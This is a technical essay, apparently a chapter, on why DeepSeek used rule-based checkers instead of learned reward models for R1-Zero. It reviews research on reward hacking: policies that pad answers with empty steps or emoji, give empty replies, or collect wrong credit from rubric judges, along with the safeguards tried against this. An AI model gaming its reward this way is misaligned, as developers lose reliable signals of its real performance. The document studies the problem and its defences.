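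However, that comparison changed two things at once. GRPO replaced the rule with a learned model's scores, but it also lowered the probability of below-average answers, while the simpler method ignored wrong answers. DeepSeek's comparison did not include GRPO with a checker, which also penalises wrong answers, as the −0.58 in the worked example shows. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned rewards were better than rules.

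The source of the reward matters most when a whole group fails. If all eight answers are wrong, a checker gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing. A reward model will almost always give them slightly different scores. If it gives four answers 0.11 and the other four 0.09, dividing by the standard deviation turns this tiny difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong. This helps if the higher-scoring answers are closer to a solution. If the difference comes from an irrelevant stylistic habit, GRPO reinforces that habit just as strongly.

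DeepSeek knew in early 2024 that such scores could mislead training. *DeepSeekMath* warns that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, even though no signal is always reliable on complex tasks. It cites PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of solutions labelled step by step, in which about 20% of the labels were wrong despite careful work by trained annotators. DeepSeek still wanted to fix the problem with better learned reward models at that point. The paper proposes reward models that handle unfamiliar questions, indicate uncertainty and score individual steps reliably, along with algorithms that tolerate noisy rewards.

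### The case for a learned reward in DeepSeek-Coder-V2

In June 2024, DeepSeek argued directly against using a checker's raw output as the reward. By then it had also used GRPO for DeepSeek-V2, the general-purpose model from which it developed DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Zhu and colleagues had about 40,000 mathematics and programming prompts for Coder-V2's reinforcement learning. They were worried about incomplete tests, as described in the previous section, so they trained a reward model on the test results.

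They expected the learned model to be more robust than the raw results and to generalise better. A model trained on unreliable labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves if the errors are scattered. For example, suppose the only tests for a list-sorting problem use lists without repeated numbers. A program that drops duplicates would pass, but a reward model could still give it a low score if it had been trained on similar programs that failed on other problems, where the tests did include duplicates. If nearly all the problems lacked such tests, the reward model could not learn that the program was wrong.

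Zhu and colleagues used the learned reward in all their later experiments after it beat the raw test results on their LeetCode problems. Their comparison is better evidence than the one in *DeepSeekMath* because it compared a learned reward with the raw signal from which the reward's training data came. However, it covers only their own tests and the length of training they tried. Their argument about missing test cases applies only to code. They also used a learned reward for mathematics, with training data based on known correct answers, but gave no separate reason for preferring it to checking the answer directly.

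The result is compatible with DeepSeek's later choice of checkers. More thorough tests remove much of the weakness that Zhu and colleagues were trying to correct, and longer training gives the policy more opportunities to find answers that a learned reward model scores too highly.

### The change to rule-based rewards

The change seems to have come in the second half of 2024. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2024, for about 10,000 updates. They called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero. The run probably used much the same kind of reward as R1-Zero, since they do not describe a separate one and they use the "Zero" label for models that, like R1-Zero, went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning.

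Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero averaged 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the base model and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, it scored 18.1%, and Qwen's version scored 4.6%. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen had released the base model, so the base model could not have learned those problems in pre-training.

DeepSeek says it ran the experiment before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The order matters because some suspect that DeepSeek's models learned to reason from OpenAI's output. Qwen2-Math-7B's public release date supports Guo and colleagues' main point, that the base model could not have learned long reasoning from text written by o1. The evidence that DeepSeek also did its training before o1's release is the company's own account. If that account is right and the run used checkers, DeepSeek was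 training with them within about three months of publishing its case for a learned reward in Coder-V2.

The same experiment suggests that what a base model has already learned may matter as well as its size. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek report that their first attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that these models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. They saw substantial gains only with larger models, of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model, improved a great deal with only 7 billion parameters.

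In their supplement's author list, Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. The two ideas therefore came from the same researcher at DeepSeek, although the company published GRPO almost a year before it described R1-Zero's checkers. Song was also an author of the Coder-V2 paper.

DeepSeek first stated a general preference for rule-based rewards in December 2024, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It still trained with GRPO, as it had for DeepSeek-V2, but now used rule-based rewards wherever a rule could check the answer and kept a learned reward model for free-form answers. DeepSeek justified this by describing rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It was already using an internal R1 model to produce training data for V3, and that experience may well have shaped the policy. A month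 later, the R1 paper gave the risk of exploitation as its first reason for avoiding neural reward models.

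## The first reason: learned reward models get exploited

DeepSeek's first reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks was that long training would exploit them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A learned reward model makes errors, so it scores some bad answers above some good ones.
2. Long reinforcement learning finds those bad answers and makes the policy produce more of them.
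3. R1-Zero's training was long.
4. So R1-Zero would have learned to exploit a learned reward model instead of getting better at reasoning.

The first premise is safe, since any network trained on a limited set of examples will misjudge some answers. The 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million rollouts in the third are documented. The argument depends mostly on the second, which doesn't specify how long is too long. A policy could also collect some undeserved reward and still improve at mathematics, so the conclusion follows only if exploitation does more harm than the learned scores do good.

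DeepSeek became more definite about the risk during 2025. In January, it wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, but reported no experiment to support this. In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues say they observed the problem, and their supplement includes a graph of it. But the graph shows a helpfulness reward model, so it supports the argument for rule-based rewards less directly than the firmer wording suggests.

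### How the true reward rises and then falls

DeepSeek cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper that measured the effect in the second premise. The paper examines how the quality of answers changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting new human ratings throughout training would be expensive, so the researchers used a second reward model in place of human raters.

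This "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, and used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Only the proxy's scores affected the policy, but the researchers could also compute the gold score at any point.

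The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The starting policy's score counts as zero. The coefficient α reflects how much real improvement the proxy's scores bring, and β reflects how quickly that improvement turns into loss. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at the peak, so:

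d at the peak = e^(α/β − 1)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton plot their coefficients instead of listing them, so the values here are only illustrative. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.72, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7.4.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

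At a KL divergence of 54.6, the policy is no better than when it started, even though its proxy score is higher than ever. Under this formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, whatever the coefficients.

Larger reward models did better. As the proxy grew, α stayed about the same while β fell steadily. In the example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

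For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

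One of their sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They chose answers by best-of-n sampling, a simpler method than reinforcement learning that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado as a swirling cloud full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored well on both. Scores on individual questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

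According to Lambert's course slides, the same pattern recurs in RLHF runs, with the training reward still climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their law, which includes the amount of preference data, accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting instead of reinforcement learning. Policy tilting directly increases the probability of high-reward outputs.

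These experiments are good evidence that a policy can get worse the longer it trains against a fixed learned reward, but we can't infer from them when R1-Zero would have peaked. The gold model scored answers to general instructions by how much people would like them, and a model trained to recognise correct mathematics might have a much smaller β. DeepSeek could also have trained a reward model far larger than 3 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that results from their artificial setting might not carry over to real ones.

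### DeepSeek's graph of reward hacking

For the second round of reinforcement learning in R1's pipeline, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning prompts. A language model picked the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek prompted it to write its own answer first, then compare the two in the pair for helpfulness, relevance and concision.

Guo and colleagues plot about 700 steps of training with this reward model. The helpfulness score rose while the policy solved a smaller share of Codeforces programming problems. The axis for the solve rate runs only from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most about eight percentage points. They call this pattern reward hacking and say that a biased reward model can worsen performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

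The graph shows that a learned reward can rise while reasoning ability falls. This is a practical reason to be cautious about learned rewards, but it doesn't test DeepSeek's argument.

First, the reward model's training data did not cover reasoning. It was trained to predict which of two answers to a general request people would prefer, so there is no reason to expect its score to track performance at competitive programming. DeepSeek's argument is about reward models that judge reasoning problems. The closest test would be to train R1-Zero against a network trained to predict whether solutions are correct, and DeepSeek has not published such a run at R1's scale.

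Second, the decline on Codeforces doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the helpfulness model. The researchers would need evidence that people found the answers less helpful while the reward model's score rose, just as the gold score fell in OpenAI's experiments. Training on general requests for 700 steps might reduce a model's programming skill even if the reward model were perfect, for example by teaching it to reason more briefly. A second run with a better reward model could have separated the two explanations, but Guo and colleagues report only one run.

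### Why R1 still used learned reward models

DeepSeek had no checker for R1's general tasks, so the choice there was between a learned reward and no reinforcement learning at all.

DeepSeek limited the risk by using the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, less than 4% as many steps as in R1-Zero's run. The short exposure makes sense given the decline in the 700-step graph, and it fits OpenAI's curve, which shows real gains early in training.

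The results suggest that DeepSeek stopped in time. Over the whole stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by about 25 points, and its AIME score rose slightly. Checkers scored the reasoning problems throughout, which probably helped to protect the AIME score. But AlpacaEval isn't an ideal test of whether the policy exploited the reward model. It also relies on a language model's preferences, so some of the same biases could raise both the reward and the AlpacaEval score.

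### Reward models for mathematics

The most direct evidence comes from smaller experiments on mathematics. Three months before R1, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of adding a learned reward model's score to a checker's reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with PPO. Every run used the checker to reward correct final answers, and most also used a learned reward model.

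They built an outcome reward model and a process reward model from the same small model. To label steps for the process reward model, they had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times and marked the latest step correct if any attempt succeeded.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Checker only | 30.58 |
| Checker and outcome reward model | 30.57 |
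| Checker and process reward model, after 1 pass through the data | 11.16 |
| Checker and standardised process rewards, after 2 passes | 29.66 |
| Checker and standardised process rewards, after 5 passes | 12.36 |
| Checker and process reward model, with limits on the reward | 31.44 |

Training with the process reward model more than halved the policy's accuracy. The reward model gave each step a score of up to 1, and the policy received the sum. On one question about a number sequence, the policy wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 without solving anything. It kept adding steps like these until the total reached 146. Later in training, some steps were a single word or an emoji.

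The checker was running the whole time, but a correct answer earned only 5 points, less than the 5.7 points from six empty steps at 0.95 each.

The standardised version is especially relevant to DeepSeek because it adjusts the step scores the way *DeepSeekMath* did. DeepSeek had reported good results with step scores in early 2024. In this experiment, they gave results nearly as good as the checker alone after two passes through the data, but the results collapsed by the fifth pass, as the second premise predicts. A short experiment can therefore make a reward model look safer than it is.

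The outcome reward model made no difference. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that it added nothing because the checker already determined exactly whether an answer was correct. The experiment was also an easy test of whether the policy would exploit the reward model. An outcome reward model scores each answer once, so the policy can't build up reward by repeating itself. The reward model could also give at most 1 point, compared with 5 from the checker, so exploiting it could never make up for a wrong answer.

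Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Stop Summation* and removed the checker's reward from some runs. They trained a process reward model on OpenAI's PRM800K dataset and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems.

They blame much of the problem on adding up the step scores. Suppose a policy writes three planning steps that score +0.5 each and then two incorrect calculations that score −0.4 each, for a total of 0.7. Leaving out the calculations raises the total to 1.5, and every further planning step adds another 0.5. In their runs with summed scores, the policy learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score across five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

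Their alternative, PURE, values a solution by its worst step, so twenty planning steps are worth no more than one. This worked well for a while. Trained this way without any checked answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached with a checker. On one benchmark, it needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the checker's results. But these figures come from the best version of the model saved during training, so they don't show what happened later.

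At training step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had started to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give no answer at all. The reward model scores each step of a solution using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening line gets a good score even if it is the whole answer. Scoring a solution by its worst step doesn't prevent this, because an answer with only one harmless step has no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

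This experiment and R1-Zero's training run both used 512 rollouts per step. Exploitation appeared in the experiment after about 138,000 rollouts, less than 3% of the number R1-Zero generated. The comparison is rough, because a much larger reward model might have lasted longer, but it would have had to last nearly 40 times as long to cover R1-Zero's full run.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reasoning without solving the problem, overly short solutions, and meaningless repetition as common forms of reward hacking. It cites work by Cheng's and Gao's groups for this list, so it adds little further evidence.

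The evidence of exploitation is weaker for outcome reward models, which would have been the simplest replacement for R1-Zero's checkers. Gao, Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and colleagues in which PPO with only a reward model made performance worse. But learned rewards improved DeepSeek's own mathematics model, and in *CodeScaler* one outperformed rewards based on test results. So learned rewards for correctness can work in at least some runs. Most of the well-documented collapses involved process reward models, where the policy can gain reward by changing how many steps it writes.

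### Language models that grade against a rubric

In a more recent approach, an existing language model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This suits questions that have no short reference answer, such as medical advice or open-ended science questions.

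In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a larger, stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers, but these grades were not used in training.

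Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated what share of this credit was wrong, meaning that all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training (%) | Wrong share of new credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Weak | Science | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
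| Strong | Medical | 92.1 | 15 to 21, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, with no upward trend |

The weak judge's agreement on medical answers was 82.9%, and only about 10% of its judgements gave credit that the panel would have refused. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. Training rewards whatever the judge credits, so a modest error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to the error rate on the answers that training produces.

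The losses also showed up on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at much the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter one.

Most of the judges' errors were ordinary. In about a third of them, a criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that did only one. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

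This study supports part of DeepSeek's argument and counts against part of it. With the weak judge, exploitation grew during training, consistent with the second premise. With the strong judge, it did not grow, at least over a run of this length. A learned scorer that is accurate enough may therefore give wrong credit at a low, steady rate while the policy keeps improving. Even with the strong judge, though, training made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics gave too little weight to those losses. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who did not see it preferred the original model's.

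### Whether safeguards would have been enough

DeepSeek could have kept a learned reward model and tried to control the exploitation. Several methods for this existed before R1.

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard in RLHF, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They compare its effect to early stopping, since the policy followed the same curve and only ended at an earlier point, but they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Gao, Xu and colleagues used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, and training with the process reward model still ruined their policy.

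A strong penalty would also have conflicted with DeepSeek's aim of letting R1-Zero move far from its starting point. DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model to allow this, and a penalty strict enough to keep R1-Zero from exploiting a learned reward model might well have prevented much of that change.

**An ensemble** scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for instance by taking the average or the lowest score. If an answer exploits a flaw in one model, the others may still score it correctly. But models trained on the same data can share flaws, such as a preference for long answers, and combining the models does not remove those shared flaws. In the title of a 2024 study cited by Gao, Xu and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

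**Limits on the reward** have produced better results. Gao, Xu and colleagues got their best score, 31.44%, by combining two limits, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets anything above zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of zero and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.7, so the policy can raise its total by avoiding bad steps but not by adding good ones. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first step's score, however many steps the policy writes.

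These limits stop a policy from gaining reward by writing endless steps. They don't prevent other exploits, and researchers have to discover each exploit before they can design a limit for it. PURE also limits the reward, but its policy learned to give empty answers instead. In tests by Gao, Xu and colleagues, two older remedies for long answers, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length, still favoured some kinds of repetition.

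*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The problem can therefore arise whenever training optimizes heavily for a signal learned from limited preferences, whether or not a separate model provides that signal.

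The gain from Clip and Delta was also small. Together they beat the checker alone by less than one percentage point in that comparison, and the reward still included the checker. A developer who already has a checker would have to train and run another model to get that gain.

**Early stopping** is simple and effective if the developer knows when to stop. The learned reward can't show when, since it usually keeps rising. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge's score was at or near its highest at the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge and measures how much the probability of an answer depends on whether the policy has the rubric in its prompt. This signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four of their runs. It may be useful for medical advice. For mathematics, a developer can check the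 answers to decide when to stop, but those checks could also replace the learned reward and would be a better one.

Stopping early also limits how much the policy can learn. DeepSeek could limit preference rewards to 400 steps because R1 had already learned to reason by then. R1-Zero was still improving after thousands of steps. If DeepSeek had trained it with a learned reward and had to stop after a few hundred steps, R1-Zero would have missed most of that training.

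Mixing in checked answers is the most promising alternative in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues gave the policy a checker's reward on a random tenth of their problems, about 800, while the process reward model scored all of them. With the worst-step method, training stayed stable and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3%, five points more than with the checker alone. But when they doubled the weight of the process rewards on another model, training collapsed at step 365, only a few updates after the first warning signs.

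Later methods also often combine the two kinds of reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a combined method for programming in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code. These results suggest that DeepSeek may not have needed to exclude learned rewards completely. They also support its decision to rely on checkers, since the most successful combinations all include a checker.

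The remaining option is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that it learns to recognise each new exploit. DeepSeek had done this in *DeepSeekMath*, and it gave the resources retraining requires as its second reason for using rule-based rewards.

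## The second reason: the cost of retraining a reward model

A learned reward model goes out of date because it is trained on answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning changed it. Guo and colleagues found that as R1-Zero's rollouts grew longer, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. A reward model trained on the early, short solutions would have seen few that contain an error, point it out and start again, so it would have had little basis for scoring such solutions.

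Cui, Yuan and colleagues measured this decline in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). They trained a process reward model on 500,000 extra examples and used it, unchanged, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward model's accuracy at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones started high and gradually fell during the run. When they kept training the reward model on the policy's latest rollouts, its accuracy rose.

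### What a round of retraining involves

DeepSeek has not published a retraining procedure for R1's reward models, but its description of how it built the helpfulness model suggests what each round of retraining would involve.

1. **Collecting fresh answers.** The reward model needs examples of what the policy writes now. Reinforcement learning produces these anyway, so they cost little extra.
2. **Labelling them.** DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The final 66,000 pairs therefore took at least 264,000 judgements.
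3. **Training the network.** DeepSeek made one pass through the pairs in batches of 256, or about 258 updates.
4. **Checking and re-tuning.** Engineers have to confirm that the new model is better than the old one, and may have to adjust how much its scores count alongside other rewards.

The helpfulness model was very large. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it had R1's architecture plus a reward head, a small component that outputs a score. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's sample instructions for running R1 are for 16 H800 GPUs, the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used for training, so one copy of the reward model would need roughly the same number.

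DeepSeek's training system reduces the memory problem by moving each model from GPU memory to ordinary memory or disk when it isn't in use. The reward model still has to score every rollout, but this is faster than generating the rollout because a network can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. R1-Zero's training already ran the reference model over each rollout to compute the KL penalty, so a reward model of the same size would have added a second pass of this kind.

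### The published training cost

Guo and colleagues give these costs for the R1 project:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. The total also excludes salaries, human annotation and the base model, which Scientific American says cost about $6 million. Guo and colleagues mention preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 GPUs, but the table lists only H800 hours. It also has no separate line for training the helpfulness and safety reward models, so their cost may be included in R1's 41,000 hours or missing from the table.

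DeepSeek never estimated what retraining would have cost, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts cost $202,000, or just under 4 cents each, which covers generating them and updating the policy. If DeepSeek had trained a reward model of the same size on 132,000 answers, the number in its 66,000 helpfulness pairs, one round would have cost about $5,000 at that rate. If it had retrained the model every 400 steps, when it replaced R1-Zero's reference model, 25 rounds would have cost about $125,000.

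The cost per answer is probably too high, since training a reward model on existing rollouts doesn't require generating text. The number of answers could easily be too low. Cui and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen team used 618,000 examples to train the reward model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and that this reward model had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the policy.

On this estimate, retraining would have raised the cost of R1-Zero's run by about 60%, but the increase would have been only about 2% of the cost of the base model. Money alone is therefore a weak explanation. Computing time may have been worth more to DeepSeek than its rental price, because US export controls had barred sales of H800s to China since 2023.

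### DeepSeek's unsuccessful process reward model

DeepSeek did try a process reward model early in R1's development. Guo and colleagues list it among their unsuccessful attempts and describe three problems.

The DeepSeek team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. A solution to an equation may divide into lines, but much of R1-Zero's reasoning consists of trying an approach, checking it and going back. Cui and colleagues add that even a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. If a policy fails to factor an equation and then switches to the quadratic formula, it is unclear whether the failed attempt should get a low score.

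Labelling the steps was also difficult. Guo and colleagues say that automated labels may not be good enough and that human labelling is hard to scale up. *FreePRM* (2025) similarly describes human labels as accurate but expensive, and automated ones as noisy and still requiring a lot of computation. If a model labels each step by continuing the solution from it eight times, as in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment, a 20-step rollout needs 160 extra continuations. Cui and colleagues say that labelling steps usually takes about ten times as many rollouts per step as labelling only whole answers.

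The third problem was reward hacking, which Guo and colleagues call inevitable once a learned process reward model is used. Here they again mention the resources needed for retraining, this time as a consequence of the hacking.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper still reports that the reward model was good at ranking several finished answers and at guiding a search for solutions. Ranking is a much safer use than reinforcement learning. If the reward model picks the best of 16 answers, it can only choose something the policy has already written, and a mistake affects one question. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake changes the policy, which then produces more answers that trigger the mistake.

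Guo and colleagues concluded that the reward model's benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation it required. They do not report the model's size, its training data or any results, so outsiders cannot judge how good the attempt was. They also say that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

### What checkers cost

Checkers also take time to run. DeepSeek ran them while it generated new rollouts, which hides the delay only if the checks finish before the system needs their results. R1-Zero took about 18 minutes per batch of 8,192 rollouts. A contest program that runs for two seconds on each of 50 tests needs 100 seconds, and many programs can run at once, so checks on contest problems can finish well within that time.

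Tests for real software projects can take much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that long evaluation times kept DeepSeek from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. A learned reward model could be faster here, because it can score a program by reading it instead of running it. DeepSeek's argument about retraining is therefore strongest for mathematics, where comparing two short answers takes almost no time.

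Rule-based checking also takes preparation. Mathematics problems need reliable reference answers, and programming contest problems need thorough tests. But most of this work happens once, while a reward model may need new training data every few hundred steps.

DeepSeek would still have had to do this work if it had used a reward model for mathematics, because the easiest way to label that model's training data is with the checker, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Training the reward model would have been additional work.

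### Training the reward model alongside the policy

Two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Cui and colleagues published PRIME, a method that removes much of the cost of retraining. It updates a process reward model at every training step without labels for individual reasoning steps.

It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how to get scores for individual tokens from a model trained only on whole answers. The reward model is itself a language model, and the method compares the probabilities it gives with those of a fixed reference model:

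score of an answer = β × log(probability under the reward model ÷ probability under the reference model)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The answer's score is therefore the sum of its tokens' scores, each calculated with the same formula.

For the question about the sum of the primes below 20, suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.20 to starting the list with 1, which is a mistake, and 0.70 to starting it with 2. After training on right and wrong answers, the reward model might give 0.05 and 0.90. With Cui and colleagues' setting of β = 0.05, the token "1" scores −0.069 and the token "2" scores +0.013. The reward model has learned to penalise the mistake although nobody labelled that step.

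In each round of training, PRIME does the following:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and a checker marks them.
2. The system drops questions that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model scores every token of the remaining answers.
4. The checker's marks serve as labels for updating the reward model.
5. The policy learns from a combination of the token scores and the checker's marks.

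Cui and colleagues start the reward model as a copy of the policy, so it needs no separate training stage. This worked better than starting from a model they had trained on 500,000 extra examples, even when they kept updating that model too. They suspect the copy did better because it learned only from the policy's own answers.

The PRIME paper tested the method on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE is older and simpler than PPO. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 steps.

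| Algorithm | Checker only (%) | Checker and PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

PRIME helped in every case, but the gain with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, was only 1.7 points. Some of these benchmarks are small (a single AIME problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points), so the smaller gains are uncertain.

With RLOO, PRIME needed 40% as many steps as the checker alone to reach the same training reward. Each step takes more computation, because the system must also run and update a reward model as large as the policy. The reduction in computing time is therefore smaller, and would disappear if a PRIME step took 2.5 times as long. Cui and colleagues point out that developers can offset some of the extra computation by leaving out PPO's value model, which brought no benefit in their tests. DeepSeek had already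 removed the value model by using GRPO.

PRIME is good evidence that retraining a reward model need not take a prohibitive amount of compute, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence about a run like R1-Zero's. PRIME's longest run, 592 steps, used about 600,000 rollouts, roughly a ninth of R1-Zero's total. When Cui and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and started from base models, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero, the models improved very quickly but stopped improving after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models' answers had become too similar to one another.

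Later papers also question how reliable these token scores are. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites findings that they can be less accurate on unfamiliar answers than scores from a reward model with a separate scoring head, possibly because they depend more on superficial features of the wording. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that the token scores fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. Frequent updates to the reward model partly make up for this weakness, so they become harder to skip.

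Other researchers have looked for cheaper labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that don't require step labels. One of them, FreePRM, derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct. These methods weaken DeepSeek's objection about labelling, but many of them still require knowing which final answers are right.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that have no checker. The method trains a reward model to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, trains the policy against that reward model, and repeats both steps. Each update of the reward model uses behaviour from all earlier versions of the policy, so that it can still detect old faults as it learns to detect new ones. The method requires expert demonstrations, which R1-Zero was meant to do without.

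### Whether cost is a separate reason

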